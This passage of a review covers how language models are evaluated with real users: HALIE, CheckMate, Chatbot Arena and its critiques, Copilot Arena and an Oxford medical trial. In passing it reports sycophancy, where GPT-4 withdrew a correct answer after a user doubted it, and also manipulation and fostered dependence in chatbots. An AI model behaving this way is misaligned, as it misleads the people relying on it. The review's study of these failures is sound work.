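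Each task used the same interface for every model. This is fair in one sense, but a plain chat box probably suited the instruction-tuned models better than Davinci and Jumbo. The researchers also left out models that were too slow, some of them 50 times slower than Davinci. The four they kept replied in under half a second on average.

Most comparisons were between different groups of people, which adds noise. If everyone had tried all four models, a summarisation session would have taken two hours instead of 30 minutes. The researchers would also have needed to choose every model in advance, which is a serious drawback when new models appear often.

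At the advertised rates, participants' pay for the quiz and the crosswords came to about $5,200 before marketplace fees. This was a fairly small part of the burden, most of which was probably the researchers' own work in building five systems, running pilots and getting ethics approval. Testing each additional model also requires new participants, whereas a static benchmark only has to be run again.

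### HELM and other later work

HELM, a public benchmark that compared 30 language models on many tasks, was an obvious place for Stanford CRFM to publish HALIE scores. CRFM had launched it a month before the HALIE paper appeared. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) reported that the first run cost $38,000 for the commercial models and took almost 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. They also wrote that HELM still lacked measures of human interaction. The full paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), named user experience as a priority and referred readers to the forthcoming work by Lee and colleagues.

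HALIE doesn't seem to have merged with Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. HELM's documentation lists ten papers that used its software, and HALIE isn't among them. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026.

Ignorance can't explain this, because all three people who wrote the HELM announcement also worked on HALIE. Part of the reason may be that the two projects had different aims. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to score the model and hold everything around it constant, but a HALIE score reflects how the user, the interface and the model perform together.

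HALIE's influence is easier to find in other researchers' ideas than in reuse of its tests. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes the framework but says that a general benchmark for interaction remains largely unexplored. HALIE's data and analysis code are public, but the code includes interfaces only for the quiz and the crosswords, so anyone using it to build such a benchmark would need to rebuild the other three.

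HUMAINE, a more recent project, measures several aspects of human-AI interaction and keeps a regularly updated leaderboard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that HUMAINE's rankings change with the users' demographic group and the aspect measured. The project shows that a leaderboard can be based on people's experience, but it concentrates on preferences, which can differ from results, as they did in HALIE's crossword task.

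### Harms that build up over many conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues take their distinction between static and interactive tests partly from HALIE and apply it to a longer timescale. They focus on "interaction harms", which develop as someone uses an AI system repeatedly. Examples include gradual manipulation, unhealthy attachment to a chatbot and too much reliance on its advice. A person might become more dependent on an AI companion over months of daily conversation, even if every reply passes a safety test.

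They give three reasons why current safety tests miss such harms. First, most tests examine one reply at a time. A flattering remark may be harmless once but harmful if repeated in every conversation. Some behaviour also appears only after several turns. In earlier work by Ibrahim and others, models' claims to have feelings or a relationship with the user tended to appear later in a conversation.

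Second, a fixed set of prompts doesn't account for differences between users, such as expertise and emotional state, that may affect how models respond. One cited experiment found more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English.

Their third and most fundamental reason is that although a program can detect manipulative language in a reply, evaluators have to measure the user to find out whether that language changed the user's decision. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify how a model's behaviour might affect people and then measure changes in their beliefs, feelings or actions.

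Researchers can study whole conversations through controlled experiments or records of real use. Experiments can establish causes but are expensive and artificial. Chat logs show natural behaviour on a huge scale, but companies hold most of them and they raise privacy problems. One study combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users' emotional well-being, though such data can't easily show whether the chatbot caused a change in well-being.

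To save money, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers first run an experiment with people to find out which model behaviours cause harm, and then test new models for those behaviours automatically. Lee and colleagues similarly say that researchers must check automatic measures against real users at least once. One check may not be enough, since a link found with one model and one group of users might not hold for others.

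The proposal is still mostly a plan. Ibrahim and colleagues note that existing research platforms mainly support single sessions, so studies over weeks or months need new tools. Researchers also can't ethically expose people to serious harm just to measure it. Simulated users avoid that problem, but their reactions may not match those of real people.

Leading laboratories had direct contact with this line of research. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI is one of the five authors, and another, Saffron Huang, worked at Anthropic when the 2025 version appeared. Lee and colleagues had already thanked Ahmad for her support with HALIE, and OpenAI and AI21 Labs for free use of their models.

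## CheckMate and mathematicians' ratings of AI assistants

HALIE's crossword players often failed to notice that a fluent answer was wrong. Mathematicians should be harder to mislead, because they can check a proof line by line. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had mathematicians work with three language models and rate every reply. They built a web platform for this, CheckMate, and released its code and a dataset of the conversations, MathConverse. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2024.

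### How a session worked

The problems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of undergraduate-level proofs. The researchers chose 54, nine from each of six topics. One asks for a proof that the arithmetic mean of some positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. The participants were unpaid volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, who took part over two and a half weeks in April 2023. A full session went as follows:

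1. The participant chose a topic, read a problem and rated their confidence that they could solve it alone.
2. They chatted with a model for up to 20 exchanges, stopping when they had enough help or had given up.
3. They went back over the conversation and rated each reply from 0 to 6, once for mathematical correctness and once for helpfulness.
4. They did the same with two other models on two new problems, then ranked the three as assistants. Ties were allowed.

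The models were InstructGPT, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, all from OpenAI. They came in random order, and participants didn't know which one they were using.

On the correctness scale, 2 means several critical errors and 6 means completely correct. On the helpfulness scale, 0 means actively harmful, 3 means unlikely to help or hurt, and 6 means definitely helpful. Participants who could already solve a problem rated helpfulness as if they were undergraduates seeing it for the first time.

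### Rankings and ratings

The study collected 25 entries with 261 exchanges between a person and a model. To protect privacy, the researchers stored no identifiers, so some people may have taken part twice. Only 15 or 16 entries (the paper gives both figures) ended with a complete ranking, and five of those rankings contained ties. GPT-4 came first most often and never came last. Participants generally preferred both chat models to InstructGPT.

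The average ratings are less tidy. Each cell below gives correctness first and helpfulness second:

| Topic | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 5.00 / 4.00 | 4.56 / 3.56 | 3.71 / 3.14 |
| Group theory | 1.77 / 1.85 | 4.00 / 3.56 | 3.83 / 3.50 |
| Linear algebra | 3.11 / 2.78 | 5.29 / 5.24 | 5.65 / 5.47 |
| Number theory | 3.16 / 2.21 | 3.55 / 3.25 | 3.15 / 3.54 |
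| Probability | 3.61 / 2.94 | 4.20 / 3.44 | 4.88 / 4.33 |
| Topology | 4.50 / 3.75 | 4.73 / 3.91 | 5.62 / 4.88 |

GPT-4 had the highest correctness rating in only three of the six topics. In number theory it was rated lowest for correctness, by a very small margin, and highest for helpfulness. Each model's ratings in a topic are based on between two and seven problems, so none of these differences means much by itself.

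### When correctness and helpfulness part

Across all replies with some mathematical content, the ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Collins and colleagues conclude that an assistant has to be mostly right to be useful, but that being right isn't enough.

Some replies were completely correct but scored only 3 for helpfulness, often because they were far too long. One participant asked how to find a particular polynomial and got a four-step explanation of how to find polynomials in general. One GPT-4 answer with several critical errors still scored 4 for helpfulness. It outlined a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed.

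An almost correct answer can be useful in the same way. When asked for a number *n* such that *n* + *k* is divisible by *k* for every *k* from 1 to 100, GPT-4 proposed the least common multiple of those numbers, minus 1. The least common multiple itself is a correct answer, so a user only has to notice that the "minus 1" is a mistake to solve the problem, but a user who misses it is left with a wrong answer and a plausible argument for it.

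The 0.83 correlation is between two ratings given by the same person, which probably inflates it. Anyone who wrongly believes a proof is likely to call it helpful too. Some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem alone did give false replies full marks for correctness. One participant later recalled asking for a sharper error estimate in a problem about fractions, getting one, and noticing only in the final review that it was wrong. The same person admitted to often being too lazy to check long replies.

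### What people asked for

Collins and colleagues sorted the messages into ten types. Over 90% of opening messages fell into four of them: asking for a definition, asking a general question related to the problem, pasting in the whole problem, or asking for help with a single step. Later messages were more varied. People asked what a symbol meant, why the model had taken a step, or whether a claim held in some other case. They also asked for examples and corrected the model, either outright or by asking a pointed question.

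People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often broke it up. The models did best on definitions and badly on corrections. In a typical bad exchange, the user pointed out a mistake, the model apologised, and its next reply repeated the mistake. Collins and colleagues call such exchanges "frustration cycles".

Two of the 54 problems contained errors, which the researchers discovered after the launch and left in to see who would notice. Participants mostly seem to have corrected them in their heads. Some typed only a theorem's name, so the model never received the faulty wording, as it would have in a static benchmark.

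### Three experts and GPT-4

Three of the researchers also questioned GPT-4 at length, without giving scores. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to show that 1 + *a*ⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in integers when *n* and *m* are greater than 1. GPT-4 started well, showing that *a* must be odd, writing *a* as 2*k* + 1 and expanding the power to get *a*ⁿ = 1 + 2*kn* + 4*s*. It then set that expression equal to 2ᵐ, omitting the 1 that the original equation adds to *a*ⁿ. Hart had it try many more times, and each attempt used a good strategy but made a different algebra mistake that invalidated the proof.

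Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, looked for the boundary between what was easy and hard for GPT-4 by making small changes to unusual problems. He asked for a set of at least five primes whose size equals its smallest member. GPT-4 gave 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, which is correct but a strange choice, since 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 is more obvious. Those primes are evenly spaced, so they appear in many articles. When Gowers asked for at least six primes, GPT-4 gave a set of six whose smallest member was 7, so the set was one prime short. He took this as a sign that GPT-4 was drawing on familiar examples.

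Wenda Li, an expert in formal mathematics, was more impressed. GPT-4 handled most of his variations on standard problems, including those with changed assumptions. But when he asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0, it withdrew its correct answer and gave the value as 0. Li suspects that training on human feedback taught the model to assume that the user is right. A test in which no one questions the model's correct answers would miss this fault.

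### What the design leaves out

CheckMate can't show whether any of the models helped. Every participant worked with one, so uplift can't be calculated. Synergy can't be calculated either, because the researchers didn't record whether participants ended up with a valid proof and didn't run the models alone on the same problems. CheckMate is a pair evaluation only in that it measures people's experience of working with a model.

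Letting people stop when they liked is realistic, but it distorts the average ratings. Participants tended to stop when both ratings were high or both were very low, and ratings generally fell as a conversation went on. Suppose two people each get a first reply rated 5. One stops there, and the other asks three more questions and gets replies rated 4, 3 and 3. The first conversation averages 5 and the second 3.75, although the model's first reply was equally good in both.

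The ranking has a similar weakness, because each person used the three models on three different problems. Someone who got an easy problem with GPT-4 may have preferred it for that reason. Such luck would even out across hundreds of participants, but 15 or 16 rankings are too few to rely on that.

The set-up may also have lowered the models' ratings in smaller ways. It capped replies at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which cut some off, and slow loading annoyed participants. The models' instructions described the user as a professional mathematician, but many participants were imagining themselves as undergraduates.

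Collins and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the problem of people grading answers they can't check. They suggest sending the conversations to outside markers and repeating the study with students who haven't met the problems before.

### Is there still anything to test?

In *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots*, Cambridge's announcement of the published study, Collins said that the models could be useful assistants but that she wouldn't use them to solve complex problems on their own. That was sound advice about GPT-4, but models have since saturated hard mathematics benchmarks and begun to settle famous open questions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) lists several results from this year, including counterexamples to Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which had stood for nearly 80 years, and to the Jacobian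 conjecture in three dimensions.

Evaluations of mathematicians working with AI may be running out of things to measure. In October 2025, *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* still described fully autonomous proofs as impossible because models made things up and were overconfident. Four months later, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presented a paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. People had only posed the questions and written up the results. If a model can prove a theorem alone, a person can't add much to a score for proving it. Some people expect the same in most other kinds of work.

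Proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking and understand the results. Jin and colleagues examined the 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between March and late August 2026. In 1,712 of them, authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI, and the monthly share rose from 1.4% to 14.1%. AI helped construct proofs in 1,225 of these papers but helped formulate problems in only 146. These figures depend on what authors chose to disclose and how an AI model interpreted it, but they suggest that people still choose most of the problems.

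Checking is also becoming a bottleneck. Journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with an AI system.

The second answer is stronger, but it needs a different test from CheckMate. Researchers could give mathematicians AI-written proofs, some with planted errors, and measure how many errors they find, how long it takes them, and whether they can adapt the argument to a new case. A model's solo score can't replace these measurements because it doesn't measure what the person has understood. In CheckMate, unsure participants gave full marks to false replies, which is a reason to expect large differences between people.

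Nobody seems to have run such a test or repeated CheckMate's blind comparison with newer models. Recent work has mostly produced tools. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a workbench in which a mathematician directs several Gemini-based agents at once. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), the mathematician points at steps in a flowchart of the proof to steer the work, and agents fill in the details. The recent paper closest to CheckMate in subject is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how people interact with AI-guided mathematical discovery.

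### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues propose a way of documenting this kind of work instead of scoring it. A "human-AI interaction card" lists, in order, what the people asked or did and what the AI system returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. They give three examples. In one, for a paper on networks, the card has this sequence:

1. The mathematicians asked for a proof of an inequality, and Gemini 3 Deep Think gave a fully correct one.
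2. They asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas.
3. They worked out the details themselves and found simpler proofs.

The cards accompany a two-part grade. A letter gives the level of autonomy: H for mainly human work, C for real collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work. A number from 0 to 4 gives the mathematical significance, from negligible to landmark. The networks paper is a C2, a collaboration of publishable standard.

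Because the prompts are public, other people can try them on another model. Feng and colleagues did this for five papers with Gemini Deep Think, which reproduced Aletheia's contribution in three. For the networks paper, it handled the first request but failed on the second, more important one. One of the five conversations was too messy to repeat exactly. Reusing a record of people at work this way takes little effort, but it evaluates the model alone because the person's side of the conversation is fixed.

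A card describes a success, so it is a poor guide to how well people and models generally work together. The networks paper, for example, grew out of a wider trial in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems. People who fill in the card are also describing their own work, and Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating what the AI did. Publishing the raw prompts partly guards against this.

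There is no clear sign that anyone outside Google DeepMind has adopted the cards. Feng and colleagues left it to mathematicians to decide on any standard, and so far authors have mostly invented their own. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) has a table that sets the AI's output beside the human contribution for each part of the paper. *From Meta Idea to Advanced Mathematical Discovery* (2026) uses a colour-coded map of an 84-page manuscript, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) has a short declaration.

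*Conference signals* (2026) frankly describes ChatGPT's contribution in a page of prose. ChatGPT found one of the theorems and the first proofs of several other results. The authors say this work would have earned any human co-authorship. They started and directed the project, simplified ChatGPT's arguments and proved the rest. They don't say how long any of this took, or how far they would have got without ChatGPT.

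## Chatbot Arena and votes from live users

In April 2023, researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. They describe it as similar in spirit to Dynabench, since visitors keep supplying new questions. Unlike most tests with live people, it became popular with AI laboratories, which began to cite its scores.

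### How votes become a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, describes the procedure:

1. A visitor types a prompt on any subject.
2. The site chooses two models and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then clicks one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.
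4. The site reveals the models' names.

Visitors only have to compare two replies, so they don't need to agree on what deserves seven out of ten. But a simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength and picks the strengths that best fit all the results. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

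P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance of winning a vote against B, leaving ties aside, is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%. With a lead of 200 points, the chance is about 76%.

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1500 doesn't stand for any fixed level of ability. The formula can also compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A will win 76% of votes against C. This works only if people's preferences are reasonably consistent from one pair of models to the next.

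Each score comes with a margin of error. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the standings. The ranges overlap, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance.

### Why it was easy to adopt

Unlike HALIE's paid participants, Arena's visitors come on their own and are unpaid, but they get free use of models that may otherwise cost money. A developer only has to provide access to its model.

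New models can also enter quickly, because developers can have visitors test a model under a code name before its release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows GPT-5 on three leaderboards on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it.

The result is one number on the same scale for every developer, which fits into an announcement more easily than HALIE's dozens of measures.

### From research project to company

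According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, the project became a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. LMArena announced that month that it had collected 50 million votes, including votes on images, video and web pages. IT之家 reported in October that Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month.

Investors have put $450 million into Arena over three rounds. The latest, in October 2026, valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena makes its money by selling detailed analyses of model performance to AI developers and other businesses, a service it launched in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from the service had reached $100 million by June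 2026. Arena therefore earns money from laboratories whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest even if it never changes a score for a customer. Its ranking code and a fraction of its data are public, so outsiders can check part of its work.

The overall standings for 16–22 November 2026, as given by IT之家, were very close. The last column applies the formula above to the scores.

| Rank | Model | Score | Expected share of votes against the leader |
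| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 49% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 48% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 | 48% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 47% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 | 44% |

A visitor comparing the first-ranked model with the twenty-second would prefer the lower-ranked one almost half the time. Claude Fable 5.2, new that week, had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which first appeared on the leaderboard in February. The votes may no longer separate the best models well, at least on the questions visitors typically ask.

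All the large laboratories had new models on the Arena leaderboard in autumn 2026. Arena can add any public model itself, so a model's presence there doesn't show that its developer still quotes Arena scores. It is unclear how many announcements from late 2026 quote them.

### What a vote measures

Suppose a visitor asks how to appeal against a parking fine and votes for the clearer of two replies. If that reply gives the wrong deadline and the appeal fails, the vote still counts, and nobody at Arena learns of the failure. As with CheckMate, nobody can calculate uplift or synergy from the results.

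Most votes also follow a very short conversation. Conversations in the January 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns, so the typical visitor asked one question, read two replies and voted. Problems that appear only after a long exchange, such as CheckMate's "frustration cycles", would rarely affect the result.

Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of experts. This is good evidence that the votes aren't random or careless, but the experts were also judging replies rather than trying to use them.

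The ratings are relative, so they also can't show whether people are more satisfied than before. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that human judges have become more demanding. If visitors grow equally critical of both replies, the ratings may not change.

### Length and style

In 2024 many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, investigated this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added each reply's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In effect, each of these features gets its own strength, so a model no longer gets credit for votes it won through longer replies.

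They divided the difference in length between the two replies by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore scores 0.02 when the replies are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

Length mattered far more than the other features. With all four taken into account, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gave length a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times that of headings.

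Li and colleagues point out that the adjustment could go too far. A longer reply may win because it explains the reasoning, and their method would count some of that real advantage as style. They wanted to run randomised experiments to separate the effect of style from that of content. By August 2025 Arena seems to have made the adjustment standard for ordinary chat.

Arena has found other biases since. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In those votes, people favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena now corrects for both biases when it calculates the scores.

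### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

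LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the public version to the site. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also promised to change its rules. In its analysis that month, the experimental Maverick was among the models that fell when LMArena adjusted for style, positive tone and emoji.

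The episode shows how a developer can raise its score by learning what voters like. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have got a different model from the experimental one that visitors voted on. The votes were genuine, and the experimental model may well have been pleasant to talk to.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined data from 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, which they disclose. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its commercial rivals.

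Singh and colleagues' most serious finding was that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only one. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

A developer can gain from this either because one version gets a high score by luck or because one really is better at winning votes. To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

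Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It calculated that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in after release. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A model that wins half of 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the luckiest would score about 25 points too high.

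Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave a larger gain, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 versions in the text and about 100 points for 10 in a summary box. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. They argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best version.

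That argument holds only if the version that wins the most votes is also the best one to use. The length effect and the Llama 4 episode are reasons to doubt that. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing a model because it suits the voters. Willison was also disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the central complaint that developers could keep their lower scores secret.

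The second criticism was that some laboratories receive much more data than others. Each comparison gives the developer a real user's prompt, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

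Arena also objected that open models had 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it said the paper claimed. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different groups of models. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose training data or code is also public, and 38.6% with open-weight models included.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. Arena fairly objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure any gain in votes from people on Arena. The result still shows that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

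Finally, Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This is unfair to the models' developers. It can also make the ratings less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry model needs enough comparisons to link old models with new ones.

### What Arena changed

In September 2025 Arena began marking scores based on pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived. It also began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The current rules, which Arena (2026) set out in April, include a public list of retired models. They also require a developer that wants a score before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem.

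Arena has not accepted the main recommendation, which was to publish every private score. Developers may still test several versions, get the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of about three versions at a time, but Arena's rules refer only to the system's capacity. The rules guarantee that at least 20% of comparisons will be between two public models, so unreleased models could appear in as many as 80%. Visitors who think they are helping to rank chatbots may be doing a lot of product testing for the laboratories.

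### Copilot Arena

One way to make votes more meaningful is to collect them while people do their own work. Copilot Arena, a free add-on for the code editor VS Code, collected votes from programmers this way (Chi, Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, 2025).

As the programmer types, the add-on shows two suggested continuations from different models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to insert the top one or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, which counts as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing. The order is random, and both suggestions appear at the same time so that the faster model has no advantage.

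Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. DeepSeek's coding model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on top. Chi and colleagues then compared their ranking with others, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order):

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Three static coding benchmarks | 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
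| Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |

The static benchmarks therefore barely predicted which model programmers would choose. Smaller models tended to do better on these benchmarks than in the editor. Chi and colleagues think the tasks explain the difference. Static coding tests mostly resemble interview questions, while programmers often needed code to fit between existing lines. Only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts were requests for this.

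With only ten models, these figures are very imprecise. A correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so even the 0.62 falls short. Some of the models also couldn't fill gaps in code properly until the researchers changed the prompts. The change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one test of this skill from 56.1% to 73.0%. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well that fix worked for each model.

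A vote in the editor is still better evidence than a vote on a website, because the programmer has a real task and will have to work with the code they choose. But half of the votes came within seven seconds of the suggestions appearing, before the programmer could have run the code. Programmers also accepted only about one in every 390 suggestions. Chi and colleagues don't report whether the accepted code worked or how much of it the programmers later kept.

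Arena now records more of what happens after a reply. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to ask again. A download is more direct evidence of a result than a vote is, because it suggests that the user found the file worth keeping, though the file may still turn out to be useless.

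Such signals can easily reward the wrong behavior. One of them, "steerability", originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, while one that made none earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to cover every reply it could judge.

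## Benchmark questions answered with real users

Most questions on Arena have no answer key, so nobody can check whether a reply left the visitor better informed. Two studies, the medical trial by Bean and colleagues and ChatBench from Microsoft Research, avoid this problem by giving questions with known answers both to models alone and to people using the same models. ChatBench uses multiple-choice exam questions.

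### The medical trial

Bean and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and collected their answers on the Dynabench platform.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on the right kind of care. In one of them, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants imagined that they were the patient and answered two questions:

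1. Which healthcare service do you need? There were five options, from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance.
2. Which medical conditions did you consider relevant to that choice?

Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed plausible conditions for each scenario. A participant's answer to the second question counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions.

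The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also put every scenario directly to each model 60 times.

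| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user | Chose the right care, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In all three groups that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of final answers and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

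The pairs also scored below the models alone on both questions, although for Llama 3 the difference in choosing care could be due to chance.

Choosing the right care probably matters more to a patient than naming the disease, and average accuracy on that choice fell only from 56.3% for the models alone to about 43% for users working with them. The models were wrong almost half the time, so even users who followed their advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place.

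The scoring may also exaggerate the much larger gap in naming conditions. A longer list is more likely to include a correct condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition probably named more. The scoring can't easily explain why the control group did better, since the same rule applied to them.

### Where the information was lost

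Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations (the middle column of the table), compared with 95% of the models' solo answers. So the models often failed to suggest a condition they would have named if given the whole scenario. About half of the people who saw a relevant condition in the chat left it out of their final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts. One person with gallstones, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions.

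In the most worrying example, two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and told the other to rest in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so it was reasonable for the advice to depend on it, but a doctor who heard the other symptoms would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly.

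Some mistakes came entirely from the models. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the user's problem. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

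### Exam questions and simulated patients

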